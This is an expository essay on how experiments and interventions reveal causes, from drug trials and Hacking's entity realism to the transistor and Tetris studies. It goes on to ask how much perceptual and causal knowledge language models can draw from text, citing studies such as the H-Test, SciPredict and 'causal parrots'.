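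Randomisation removes common causes of the assignment and the outcome. If doctors choose who gets the drug, they will give it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, who are more likely to be resistant. A coin toss is unrelated to blood pressure or resistance. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) describes this as breaking the selection bias that confounds observational data. Randomisation works even for confounders that nobody has measured or thought of, which is its main advantage over adjusting for blood pressure.

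But randomisation balances the groups only on average. If a quarter of patients are resistant, a group of ten will contain five or more resistant patients about 8 per cent of the time. In a group of a thousand, the chance that half or more will be resistant is practically zero.

Neither a control group nor random assignment removes the placebo effect. Patients who know they are getting a drug may expect to get better and recover faster for that reason, even if the drug does nothing. The assignment then affects recovery through their expectations rather than through the drug. Blinding prevents this by giving the control group an identical-looking pill and not letting anyone involved know which patients have the real one. Nurses then can't give one group extra care, and the hopes of the people assessing recovery can't influence their judgements. Blinding also matters when an instrument such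 as a light sensor takes the measurements, because someone's hopes for the result might influence which readings they throw out.

Trials often do not meet the requirement that *I* be the only cause of *X*. The experimenter decides which pills patients get, but patients decide whether to take them, and those who feel worst may stop. Some useful experiments add to the usual causes of *X* instead of replacing them. For example, an experimenter might give randomly chosen people extra income on top of what they already have. This "soft" intervention can still show the effects of income because the extra amount is unrelated to people's other income.

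All four conditions use causal terms, so an experimenter must already know something about causes to recognise an intervention. Cartwright's saying "no causes in, no causes out", which Bareinboim and colleagues quote, applies to experiments too. The first thermometers raised a similar problem, because testing the law of expansion seemed to require a thermometer. Woodward answers that the experimenter need not know whether *X* affects *Y*. In the lamp example, the person must know that the battery has no connection to lamp Y except possibly through lamp X, but that is a different and usually easier question. Woodward's answer seems right, although it means that no one can start experimenting without knowing something about causes.

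From an early age, people achieve one thing by doing another. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price think this experience gives people the idea of bringing something about, without requiring any earlier idea of cause. If Menzies and Price are right, a system without that experience would have to get the idea some other way.

Freely choosing an action does not make it a proper intervention. An experimenter could read the air pressure each morning and freely set the barometer needle to match, and the needle's position would still correlate with storms without causing them. An intervention also doesn't need a person, since a natural process can meet all the conditions. A model connected to a heater can therefore intervene on a beaker's temperature as well as a chemist can. It can also make the same mistake. If it heats only the beakers that already look clear, the heated beakers will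 be clearer whether or not heat helps. The model could avoid this by using software-generated random numbers to choose which beakers to heat.

### Where experiments fail

Some manipulations change more than the experimenter intends. Heating a beaker to see whether a powder dissolves better also evaporates some of the water, leaving less for the powder to dissolve in. A lid prevents this, but the experimenter has to think of it. Randomising which beakers are heated does not help, because every heated beaker loses water.

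One cause can also mask another. Geneticists may switch off a gene to find out whether it produces a trait, and find that the trait is still there. The gene may have been producing the trait until it was switched off, when a second gene took over. To test for this, they can keep the second gene inactive while switching the first on and off. They can also keep the first inactive and vary the second.

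Two effects of a single cause can also cancel out. Suppose an exercise programme burns 300 calories a day but makes people eat 300 calories more. A perfectly run trial would find no change in weight. That result is correct for the programme as a whole, but it does not show that exercise uses no energy. An experimenter who kept everyone's meals the same would see them lose weight. Each of these tests requires combining interventions, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of causes.

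A correct result may not hold elsewhere. In the invented drug example, a quarter of patients are resistant, and giving everyone the drug lowers survival from 40 to 25 per cent. In a region where 60 per cent are resistant, giving everyone the drug would raise survival from 54 to 60 per cent. The drug works the same way in both places, but a trial in one would lead to the wrong advice for the other.

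The mechanism may differ too. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026), a paper about hospital records, points out that "the same biological mechanism at every site" is a claim about interventions. It means that setting a patient's physical condition to a given state would have the same result at every hospital. The theorem shows that records alone cannot establish this. Scale models have a related problem, because processes that hardly matter in a small model can become important at full size.

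Finally, people cannot intervene on everything. For example, no one can move the Moon to see what happens to the tides. Even a being that could push it with a massive object might spoil the experiment, because the object's own gravity would affect the tides. Woodward still counts the claim that the Moon causes the tides as meaningful and true, because we can work out from Newton's theory of gravity what would happen if only the Moon's pull changed. He contrasts this with changing a raven into a lizard or a kitten, where we have no theory that clearly predicts the result because it is unclear what the change would be.

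Sometimes a cause varies without anyone intervening. The Moon's distance from the Earth changes over about 27.6 days, and tides tend to be larger when the Moon is close. The Sun also raises tides, but the alignment of the Sun and the Moon repeats on a different schedule, so people can separate the two effects with a long enough record. This is still an observation, and it supports a causal conclusion only because there is good reason to think nothing else that moves the sea follows the Moon's distance.

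Earthquakes and the early universe are harder cases. Menzies and Price suggest that people can call friction between continental plates a cause of earthquakes because seismologists can manipulate artificial models of the plates. The encyclopedia's objection is that a model is relevant only if the same causal processes operate in it as in the Earth, and whether they do is part of what people want to find out. Claims about the first moments of the universe similarly rely on physics that people have tested in laboratories. People can check the predictions of that physics against what telescopes detect today, but they cannot change the starting conditions.

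## Knowledge gained by changing the world

A drug trial uses an intervention to answer a question someone has already asked. People also change the world to produce effects nobody has seen before, to use one thing to investigate another, to make a problem easier, or to test whether they understand something well enough to build it.

### Creating phenomena

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking claims that a chief role of experiment is to create phenomena, though most people would say that experimenters discover phenomena that were already there. He means regular effects that did not exist in a pure state anywhere until someone built the apparatus, not the things involved in them. *Did Hacking Convert?* quotes him as saying that he thought of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, as created, but not the electrons. In a review of Peter Galison's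 *How Experiments End*, Hacking (1990) credits the physicist James Clerk Maxwell with showing that experimenters do this by shielding the apparatus from disturbances, which separates out an effect that does not occur by itself in nature.

The transistor effect of 1947 is an example of knowledge gained by changing the world, and Gelfert (2003) explains how it came about in *Manipulative success and the unreal*. Semiconductors conduct electricity less well than metals but better than insulators. Where a metal touches a semiconductor, current flows much more easily in one direction than in the other. People had used semiconductors for about a century before quantum theory offered an explanation of their behaviour, and an early model based on that theory predicted the wrong direction for the current.

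The physicist William Shockley thought that an external electric field could control the current at such a contact, so that a weak signal would control a stronger one. His colleagues John Bardeen and Walter Brattain tried various shapes, liquids and connections without much success. Then they used two sharp metal points as contacts, accidentally put one in the wrong place, and the device amplified.

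It did so only when the voltage was the opposite of what they had planned. Instead of electrons, the contact was injecting positive charges called "holes" into the semiconductor. A hole is a place where an electron is missing. When a neighbouring electron fills a hole, it leaves a new one behind, so the hole moves in the opposite direction to the electron, like an empty seat when everyone in a row moves up by one.

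Hacking can accept that the laws behind the effect had always held, because his claim is about the effect. Nobody could have found it by watching crystals, however long they watched. Likewise, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that pressing a car's gas pedal causes the car to move, although that causal relation did not exist until people built it. A closed model trained on everything written by 1946 could have learned about semiconductors and Shockley's idea, but the idea would have led it to predict the wrong voltage.

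### Electrons as tools

Hacking also thinks that using something is the best reason to believe it exists. He describes a friend at Stanford who was looking for fractional electric charges on a ball of niobium, a metal. To change the ball's charge, the friend's team sprayed it with electrons or with positrons, their positively charged counterparts. Hacking says this made him a realist: "if you can spray them then they are real."

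Hacking's main example is PEGGY II, a device that fires electrons with their spins aligned. Physicists used it to show that one kind of interaction between particles differs from its mirror image. Sidzińska, in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, stresses that in Hacking's argument the builders designed the device from the start around a few basic facts about electrons, rather than inferring that electrons exist after seeing it work. Hacking calls these facts home truths. Physicists who disagree about the theory of the electron can share them, and Hacking expected PEGGY II to keep working even if the theory needed radical revision.

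In the book's last chapter, *Experimentation and scientific realism*, Hacking says that the strongest evidence for things nobody can observe comes from using them as tools, not from testing hypotheses about them. His position, called entity realism, is that one can believe in certain entities without believing that theories about them are true. He follows the philosopher John Dewey in rejecting the idea that knowledge is passive representation of the world. Someone who only compares representations with each other can never check whether they match anything else. A closed model has this problem because it can check a sentence only against other sentences.

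One objection is that people have successfully used things that do not exist. The chemist Georg Ernst Stahl transformed substances by adding or removing phlogiston, a material he thought escaped from things when they burned. Count Rumford used mirrors and cones to direct "frigorific rays", which he took to be rays of cold. Phlogiston and frigorific rays both seem to pass Hacking's test.

Sidzińska replies that something real must have produced the effects, even if people misdescribed it. In the nineteenth century, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis suspected that colleagues who examined corpses were carrying "cadaveric particles" to women in labour. He got them to wash their hands, and fewer women died of childbed fever. The particles were bacteria, though he had no theory of infection. She concludes that successful manipulation shows that something exists but doesn't show exactly what it is.

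This reply also works for phlogiston and cold rays, but less comfortably, because Stahl and Rumford were manipulating something real that moved in the opposite direction from what they thought. A chemist today would say that Stahl was removing oxygen when he thought he was adding phlogiston, and what Rumford took for cold arriving was heat leaving.

Gelfert argues that holes in a semiconductor raise the same difficulty for present-day physics. Experimenters can inject holes and even align their spins, so by Hacking's test they should be real. But electrons are the only charged things that move freely in a semiconductor. A hole is an effect of a vast number of electrons acting together, so Gelfert denies that manipulation is enough to show that an entity exists.

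Sidzińska can answer that the electrons are real and that people were manipulating them all along. This keeps the claim that something was there but gives up much of what made the slogan attractive. The philosopher Alan Musgrave jokes that he believes in hobgoblins but has no beliefs about what they do or what they are like, which amounts to believing nothing. Semmelweis at least knew where his particles came from and how to get rid of them. Successful manipulation supports claims of this kind better than it supports claims about what a thing is made of. A connected model could find a procedure that worked every time and still describe the ingredients wrongly.

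Another objection is that nobody can manipulate a distant star or a gravitational lens, which is a massive object that bends passing light. The philosopher Dudley Shapere argues that we have good reason to believe in gravitational lenses anyway, because they have observable effects on light. Hacking was reluctant to say that anyone observes them. His defenders reply that manipulating something is sufficient for believing in it but not necessary, so the test leaves open whether stars are real. Sidzińska considers this caution a strength, because scientists have often been wrong about things that seemed obviously real. But it also means that manipulation cannot be the only test, since people have excellent evidence for stars from instruments and from physics they had tested on Earth.

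### Changing the surroundings to make a problem easier

Some actions are useful mainly because they reduce how much someone must remember, how many mental steps they must take, or how likely they are to make a mistake. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, call these epistemic actions. An example is partly sorting nuts and bolts before assembling something. A pragmatic action, by contrast, brings someone physically closer to a goal.

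Kirsh and Maglio studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which shapes made of four squares fall down the screen. Players turn the shapes and move them sideways to fill complete rows, which then disappear. The players often turned a shape more than they needed to, or moved it away from its destination and back, even though shapes fall one square every fifth of a second at first and every tenth of a second later in the game. Moving a shape to the wall and counting squares from there lets the player check which column it is above. Turning it on the screen shows how it would fit, so the player does not have to imagine it.

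Kirsh and Maglio claimed that players take more epistemic actions as they improve. But Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, studied 173 games by 59 players, whose best qualifying scores ranged from 867 to 236,305, and found that these actions first became more common with skill and then much rarer. That was by their loosest definition, which counted any shape that a player moved both left and right. By stricter definitions, epistemic actions were very rare at every skill level. The researchers had expected a decline because practice makes mental steps faster. However, a record of keystrokes can't show whether a player who moved a shape right and then left was taking an epistemic action or had changed their mind.

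The two studies also differ on one useful move. In Kirsh and Maglio's version of the game, a new shape came into view gradually, and turning it early could reveal which shape it was. Destefano and colleagues do not count this as an epistemic action, because it provides information that the player could not get by thinking. For overcoming perceptual limits, though, such actions matter more than those that only save mental steps. A closed model can save steps by writing intermediate results into its reply, as people do on paper, but it cannot act to reveal new information, as the player does by turning the shape.

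### Building something to test understanding

Kirsh and Maglio also tested a standard account of how people play Tetris by writing a program, RoboTetris, that follows it. On this account, players take in the screen, recognise the shapes, choose the best place for the new one and work out the moves to get it there. RoboTetris does exactly this and plans only the moves it needs. A player that worked this way would have no reason to move a shape away and back, as people do, so the account could not explain their behaviour, even when Kirsh and Maglio allowed the steps to overlap. A description in words might have hidden this gap because it doesn't have to specify every move, as a program does.

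Building can expose mistakes in understanding, although a failure can also come from poor workmanship. Success is harder to interpret. People built working steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, and Bardeen and Brattain got their amplifier partly by misplacing a contact. Building tests understanding better when people use an explanation to predict what a device will do and when it will fail. The first transistor showed a gap in its makers' understanding because it worked with what they had thought was the wrong voltage.

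### How children and adults choose what to change

Yiu and colleagues suggest that people look for actions that give them both control and variety. They use a measure called empowerment, which comes from research on artificial agents. It is based on the mutual information between actions and outcomes, or how much knowing the action *a* helps to predict the outcome *o*:

*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *o*) log₂ [*p*(*o* | *a*) / *p*(*o*)], summed over all pairs of *a* and *o*.

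A light switch with two settings, each used half the time, gives 1 bit, while a dimmer with eight settings, used equally often, gives 3 bits. If turning the dimmer produced a random brightness, *p*(*o* | *a*) would equal *p*(*o*), and the dimmer would give 0 bits, making it less empowering than the switch.

The study tested this on 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults, using pictures of three machines. A narrator dropped stars into large, medium and small slots, three times each. One machine always produced stars of the same size, another produced stars that matched the size of the slot, and the third produced stars of random sizes. If all the slots are used equally, knowing the slot gives about 1.58 bits of information about the star's size for the matching machine and 0 bits for the other two.

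Each machine then got an extra-small slot, and the participants had to make an extra-small star. Among adults, 81 per cent correctly picked the new slot on the matching machine, compared with 46 per cent of children. When participants had to make hats of various sizes, adults chose a suitable slot 87 per cent of the time and children 56 per cent.

In a follow-up with 66 children and 60 adults, the participants themselves dropped the stars into the machines. One machine let them control size while brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73 per cent of children and 80 per cent of adults chose the one that let them control size. Most participants could therefore ignore an obvious change that their actions did not control.

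These choices show that people can recognise which machine will do a given job, but not that they seek control for its own sake. Participants in the first study also said which machine they would keep. For work, 49 per cent of children and 75 per cent of adults chose the matching machine. For play, 59 per cent of adults did, but only 31 per cent of children, who chose almost evenly among the three machines. This only weakly supports the idea that empowerment guides children's play.

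Older experiments with infants, which Yiu and colleagues also describe, support it better. Researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Babies as young as three months kicked to make it move, and in a later study they alternated between kicking and keeping still, as if to compare the results. Two-year-olds who saw a hand push a toy car into a block and turn on a light then did it themselves. When the car moved on its own, they learned to expect the light but did not try to produce it. Children could use such correlations from about age four. This fits Menzies and Price's view that the idea of causing something comes from acting, although the two-year-olds learned by watching someone else act.

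### What an agent needs in order to learn this way

An agent can learn the effects of its actions only if it can take more than one. A baby whose foot is not tied to a mobile can still watch it move, but can't compare the effects of kicking and keeping still. If only one action is possible, the mutual information between actions and outcomes is zero, however varied the outcomes are.

The agent also needs to be able to detect the results of its actions, including unexpected ones. Percy Spencer was working with microwave equipment meant for radar when a chocolate bar melted in his pocket, and he discovered that the equipment could heat things. A connected model running the same equipment would have needed a temperature sensor in the right place to detect the heating.

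Finally, it needs repeated attempts. As with the two lamps, one success may be luck, since a machine that produces three sizes at random will match the slot about one time in three. Experimenters also repeat their attempts to improve the apparatus until the effect appears regularly, as Bardeen and Brattain did. A connected model can do this too if it has enough materials and a record of its earlier attempts.

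## What text carries of other people's perception and measurements

A closed model cannot switch on a lamp or heat a beaker, but its training text includes reports from millions of people who have done such things. Philosophers say that someone who learns a fact from what another person says or writes learns it by testimony. People depend on testimony for most of what they know, including the facts of their own birth and, for all but a few, the distance to the Moon.

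Text states some of this knowledge directly, as in "bananas are yellow", but some is only in the pattern across many statements. Writers describe orange as a reddish yellow and turquoise as a greenish blue, but hardly anyone describes a paint as reddish green. A model can use such remarks to place orange between red and yellow, and turquoise between green and blue. With enough of them, it can arrange the colours in a circle, even if none of the writers mentioned one.

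In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT models judge how similar pairs of colours, sounds and other stimuli were, and compared the answers with six datasets from experiments on human perception. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six and reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, on which notes an octave apart lie close together. Marjieh and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on the perceptual information in language, since a better model might extract more from the same text.

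### What blind people know about colour and visibility

Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* describes an experiment in which blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to give "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they explained colours in similar ways. This is nearly the reverse of what the philosopher John Locke argued, which was that someone born blind could learn isolated facts about colour, such as that marigolds are yellow, but would not understand colour.

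In 2019 Judy Kim and her colleagues asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults what animals look like. According to Inverse, the blind participants worked out an animal's appearance from other things they knew about it, instead of memorising each fact. But they had significant difficulty sorting animals by colour, according to *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Some properties are easier to infer than others. Someone who knows that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that they are pink.

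Akshi, Pernell and colleagues compared people and models in *Language captures rich information about perceptibility* (2024). Sighted adults, adults blind from birth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged from verbal descriptions how likely someone would be to see or hear an object. The object was next to the observer, across the street or a block away, and the observer either glanced or stared. For sight, the object's size also varied. Blind and sighted people gave highly consistent answers, and both models' answers correlated highly with theirs. GPT-4's answers changed with size, distance and duration much as people's did.

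Both models underestimated what people can perceive. A high correlation does not rule this out, because subtracting 20 points from every judgement leaves the correlation unchanged. A blind person could correct the error for sounds by walking a block away and listening, but a closed model would need someone to do that and report back.

These comparisons do not fully isolate text. Blind people can touch and hear, as Yang and colleagues point out, and OpenAI reported training GPT-4 on images as well as text. GPT-3.5 accepted only text, so its answers are better evidence of what text carries.

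### The H-Test

A person reading a page sees the shapes of the letters and knows how the words sound, but a text-trained model receives only a number for each token. Bruce Lee and JaeHyuk Lim devised the H-Test to find out what such models miss (*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, 2024). In each of its ten tasks, the model sorts phrases into two groups. One task separates phrases that repeat a word, such as "Book wall fast fast jumps", from phrases that don't. In others, the groups depend on rhyme, a stray capital or whether the phrase begins with a vowel. The model gets up to 50 sorted examples but isn't told the rule.

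Guessing would score 50 per cent. People got everything right, while six language-only models averaged between 45 and a little over 60 per cent. Larger models from the same family often did no better, more examples hardly helped, and reasoning step by step generally lowered the scores. Lee and Lim also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of each task, but its scores did not improve significantly.

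GPT-4, however, scored over 80 per cent. Lee and Lim could not reproduce this a few weeks later, so they replaced it with a result from GPT-4o, which averaged 75.0. Claude 3 Opus averaged 76.2, compared with just over 60 for Claude 2. Both newer models take images, but they also differ from their predecessors in many other ways, any of which could explain the higher scores.

Lee and Lim came closer to an intervention by comparing Yi, a language model, with LLaVA, which developers made by adding vision to Yi. The average score rose from 30.7 for Yi to 54.9 for LLaVA, which is still close to guessing. Lee and Lim attribute the rise to LLaVA being better at following instructions. They had also planned to test whether the newer models' architecture was responsible for their performance, but the smaller models they could use mostly failed to understand the task. They write that they do not know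 how GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus do the task.

The paper's title attributes the models' failures to a lack of sensory experience, but the results support this less well than they seem to. Models may fail the spelling tasks because they receive words as numbered tokens, and the number for "elephant" does not show that the word starts with a vowel. Tokens cannot explain why most of the models scored near 50 per cent on the task with repeated words, since "fast fast" normally reaches a model as the same number twice. Those models had the information but failed to pick out the difference that mattered. Lee and Lim withheld the rules because a model that knew to look for vowels could recall that "elephant" begins with E and that E is a vowel.

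Later models know a great deal about spelling and sound when a question names the property. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested over 100 models on what teachers of early reading need to know about English, including phonics. The leading models scored above 90 per cent, while models small enough for a phone or tablet averaged 47 per cent. A model that does well on this benchmark may still score poorly on the H-Test, where it has to discover what to look for.

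### Prompts and questions about the senses

A model may also have perceptual information in its weights that it uses only when a prompt calls for it. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave picture captions to Qwen3, a model trained only on text. The model continued each caption for 128 tokens, after a prompt that cued it to see the scene, to hear it, or to do neither.

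While a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, and Wang and colleagues averaged these into a single list for each caption. They looked up the captions with the most similar lists, called nearest neighbours, and did the same for the matching pictures in a model trained only on images. Their alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

Align = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*(*i*) ∩ *N*′(*i*)| / *k*

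Here *n* is the number of captions, *k* is the number of neighbours, and *N*(*i*) and *N*′(*i*) are the two sets of neighbours for caption *i*. If three of the ten neighbours match, that caption contributes 0.3.

Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without a cue, the model wrote about the dish's origin, and the neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, it described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the neighbours were other foods. Overall, the cue to see raised alignment with the image model and lowered it with a model trained on sounds, and the cue to hear had the opposite effects. Removing sensory words from the model's continuations lowered the alignment. So did adding ten random visual words to the captions, which suggests the details had to suit the scene.

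The practical gain was small. A text-only Qwen3 model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, and a prompt to imagine seeing the pictures raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14. A vision model had written the captions, so the text-only model still relied on a system that had processed the pictures. Grouping foods with foods also involves only broad categories, on which image and language models tend to agree.

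Training on images helps less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues compared 30 models, some with vision and some without. Part of their test was 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, which seven graduate students also answered. In four cases they could compare a text-only model with a version of it that had vision added, and vision raised the score by only 2.32 points on average. These are some of the results, in per cent:

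| | Sight | Other senses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.2 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (takes images) | 60.0 | 91.6 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2-72B (text only) | 52.8 | 86.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B (vision added) | 54.5 | 87.5 | 63.9 |

Models did worst on sight, but the best of them matched people on hearing, touch, taste and smell. The type of question explains much of this. A typical touch question is which fruit has the roughest skin, and many people have described pineapples in writing. Many of the visual questions involve turning or folding something, such as which way a 7 opens after a 45-degree turn, and few people have written that down. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on part of the test raised its score from 58 to 79 per cent, but it reached only 67 per cent on the three spatial categories, compared with 91 per cent for people.

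A model can also answer such questions correctly while poorly capturing how people experience things. For example, it can correctly say that pineapples are rough without reproducing how strongly people associate a word with touch. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 concepts and found that models without sensory input did not recover the features related to sensing and moving.

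### Text as a perceptual signal

If text carries this much information, reading might itself be a way of taking in information about the world. In *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, Yetman (2025) argues for a cautious version of this idea. Perception starts when light, pressure waves or airborne chemicals reach a creature that can respond to them. Yetman argues that human writing carries enough information about the world to play the same part for a suitable agent, and that recent language models are suitable agents. Yetman accepts that this does not make them perceivers, but concludes that a model can achieve grounding, the relation that makes a word be about something in the world, from text alone.

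Information theory puts a limit on the first premise. Let *X* be the state of some object, *Y* what a writer perceived or measured, *T* the text and *M* what a model takes from it. If the model has no other source of information about *X*, then

*I*(*X*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, the same measure that separates a dimmer from a light switch. Each step can lose information about the object but cannot add any. A thermometer that shows one of 100 equally likely temperatures gives the writer about 6.6 bits. If the writer notes only "warm" or "cold", the text carries at most 1 bit, and no reader can recover the rest.

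But this limit applies to all the writers together, and together they may have recorded more than any of them noticed. Suppose a storm moves straight from one town to another 60 kilometres away, and a diarist in each town writes down that it arrived at two o'clock in the first and four o'clock in the second. Neither diarist perceived its speed, but a reader can work out that it was 30 kilometres an hour. A closed model can therefore arrive at facts that nobody sensed or wrote down, as long as its text contains the information needed to work them out.

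Text also depends on what its writer believes. Someone who mistakes a fox for a dog will write "dog" in their diary, but a photograph would still show a fox. Other witnesses can correct the mistake, much as a second kind of microscope can reveal errors in the first one's images. But the witnesses must be independent, and writers often copy each other.

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), the psychologist Stevan Harnad, who formulated the symbol grounding problem, rejects this conclusion. He thinks models do well because they draw on an enormous amount of text by people whose words are grounded. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. In his view, a model has no such starting point, because grounding requires being able to act on the things that words refer to.

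The colour wheel and the judgements of visibility support Yetman's premises, although the H-Test shows that models do not respond to everything in their input. These results do not settle the dispute with Harnad over whether information is enough for grounding. The comparison with light fits a connected model better than a closed one. When a sensor sends "41 per cent of light transmitted", the text depends directly on the beaker at that moment, not on anyone's belief about the powder.

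### Predicting experiments instead of running them

Reading could replace some experiments if it let a model predict their results. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 405 questions based on physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025, so that the results would not be in the models' training data. Each question describes a real experiment and what the researchers measured, and the model must choose an outcome, describe it or give a number. The 15 models had no web search, so they were closed models for this test, although many also take images. They scored between 14 and 26 per cent, while human experts in the relevant subfields scored about 20 per cent.

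Even these scores are partly due to chance. About 40 per cent of the questions are multiple choice, with three or four options. If each has one right answer, guessing on these questions alone would give an overall score of 10 to 13 per cent. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options and asked for written answers, accuracy fell for almost every model.

A list of relevant facts, chosen by experts, raised accuracy by about three points. The models already contained more than 70 per cent of those facts, yet most did better when the prompt included them. Lists that the models generated usually made their predictions worse. Part of the difficulty is therefore picking out which of the facts a model contains matter in a particular case, as it was with the repeated words in the H-Test.

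Experts were much better than the models at judging when a prediction could be trusted. They rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. Their predictions were right about 5 per cent of the time on questions they rated 1, and about 80 per cent of the time on those they rated 5. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time whatever rating they gave. A laboratory that used its experts' predictions in place of the experiments they rated 5 would be wrong about one time in five, compared with about four times in five if it relied on a model's ratings and predictions.

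The models scored higher on the questions that experts considered predictable. They had some of the relevant knowledge but could not tell where it applied. Sehwag and colleagues do not treat the human score as a ceiling, because a model could combine knowledge from more fields than any one person. The newest models they tested date from late 2025, so later ones may do better. Still, the experts' low score suggests that the published record often did not determine the result and that someone had to run the experiment.

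### What nobody wrote down

Text cannot supply a measurement that nobody made. A model may be able to estimate it, as a chemist might use data on similar salts to estimate how well a new salt dissolves. But if the new salt is an exception, only a test will show that.

Failures often go unpublished, which can make the written record misleading as well as incomplete. If 20 laboratories test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a result that looks like success, the chance that at least one will get such a result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If only successes are published, a reader might find one positive trial and no trace of the other 19. Reading more papers would not help, because whether a trial was published depended on its result. SciPredict has the same problem, since all its questions come from experiments that researchers chose to write up.

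People also leave out what they have no good words for. Trott gives the example of faces, which people see every day but can hardly describe. English speakers agree less on words for smells than on words for sights. Speakers of Jahai, who are hunter-gatherers, name both equally consistently, so the difficulty depends partly on the language. People can sometimes reduce it. On the McGill Pain Questionnaire, patients choose from groups of similar words, such as "throbbing", "pulsing" and "beating" for rhythmic pain, and some groups help to identify the cause. The thought experiment about Mary the colour scientist raises the separate question of whether words could ever convey what it is like to feel pain or see colour.

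Trott points out that this makes the limits of text hard to test. A text-only model can only be tested on questions whose answers can be put into words, so it could in principle have learned those answers from text. A low score may therefore reflect what people happened not to write or what the model failed to learn, but it cannot show that something is impossible to write.

Skills are a more practical gap in what text carries. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None had managed it from written sources alone, and all who succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had a working laser. Knowledge that people use without putting it into words is called tacit knowledge. Some of it here was skill, but some consisted of details that the builders did not know were important, such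 as the length of a connecting wire. Once someone discovers that the length matters, they can write it down. A connected model that could change the wire might discover this by trial, but a closed model reading the original instructions would have no reason to suspect it.

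## Learning about causes, and how to experiment, by reading

A chemistry textbook can teach a student facts about causes, such as that heating water lets it dissolve more sugar. It can also teach a method for finding causes, such as heating one of two identical beakers and comparing them. The student can then use the method on a powder that the book doesn't mention, if they have the powder and a heater. A text-trained model might learn the facts, the method or both.

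### Causal facts in text

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone almost never determine what an intervention would do. A language model only observes its training text, so the theorem might seem to rule out causal knowledge in any such model, however large. Bai (2025) argues for a similar limit in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* by equating next-token prediction with Granger causality, which requires only that the past of one thing help to predict another, as barometer readings help to predict storms without causing them.

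*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out a "loop hole" in the argument from the theorem, which is that the text itself may state causal facts. Someone could work out that altitude affects temperature by recording both for many cities and mountains and making suitable assumptions, or they could read it on Wikipedia. A closed model learns it the second way, so it needs no temperature measurements.

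They illustrate this with a well-known correlation. Countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per person, probably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, three fair coins are flipped for each country, and the third stands for wealth. A country eats a lot of chocolate if the first and third coins land heads, and has many laureates if the second and third do.

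Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. These figures do not show whether giving people chocolate would produce laureates. But if a text adds that chocolate has no effect on prizes and that wealth explains the correlation, the answer follows:

*P*(*Y* = 1 | do(*X* = 1)) = *P*(*Y* = 1) = 1/4

where *X* is high chocolate consumption and *Y* is a high number of laureates. The added sentence is an ordinary piece of training text, but it answers a question about an intervention.

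Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the fact and reciting it reduced the training error. They therefore call models "causal parrots" and expect them not to generalise beyond the facts that people have stated. They have not proved the conjecture. A proof would require tracing the facts in the training data and showing that recitation was the best way to reduce the error, which they consider infeasible or at least extremely difficult.

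Their tests of closed models give it mixed support. GPT-3's answers about which quantities affect which changed considerably with the wording of the question, as one might expect if it were reciting. GPT-4's answers are harder to explain this way, because it correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things with names like "Quab" and "Wahrg", although nobody had written about what these things cause. It could have learned from text that if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third, but it still had to apply this rule to new words.

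*Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models understand what an intervention changes. A prompt might state that A causes B, that B causes C, and that someone has set B from outside. Changing A then no longer affects C, but changing B still does. The researchers named the variables with random letters and counted an answer only if the model had also understood the causal diagram before the intervention. GPT-4 scored 100 per cent in five of the eight conditions and between 78 and 96 per cent in the rest. LLaMA-2, an older model from Meta, scored between 16 and 69 per cent.

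Other questions used real quantities whose relation the models had probably memorised, such as altitude and temperature. If someone sets a room's temperature with a heater, altitude no longer determines it, so a model that only repeated the memorised relation would answer wrongly. The GPT-4 models did about as well on these questions as on the ones with random letters.

These results count against the conjecture if it means that models recite particular facts. If it means that they recite general rules, then they are doing what a student does when applying a textbook rule to an unfamiliar problem, which people usually call understanding. In both studies, however, the prompt stated what caused what, so the models worked out the consequences of causal facts but did not discover any.

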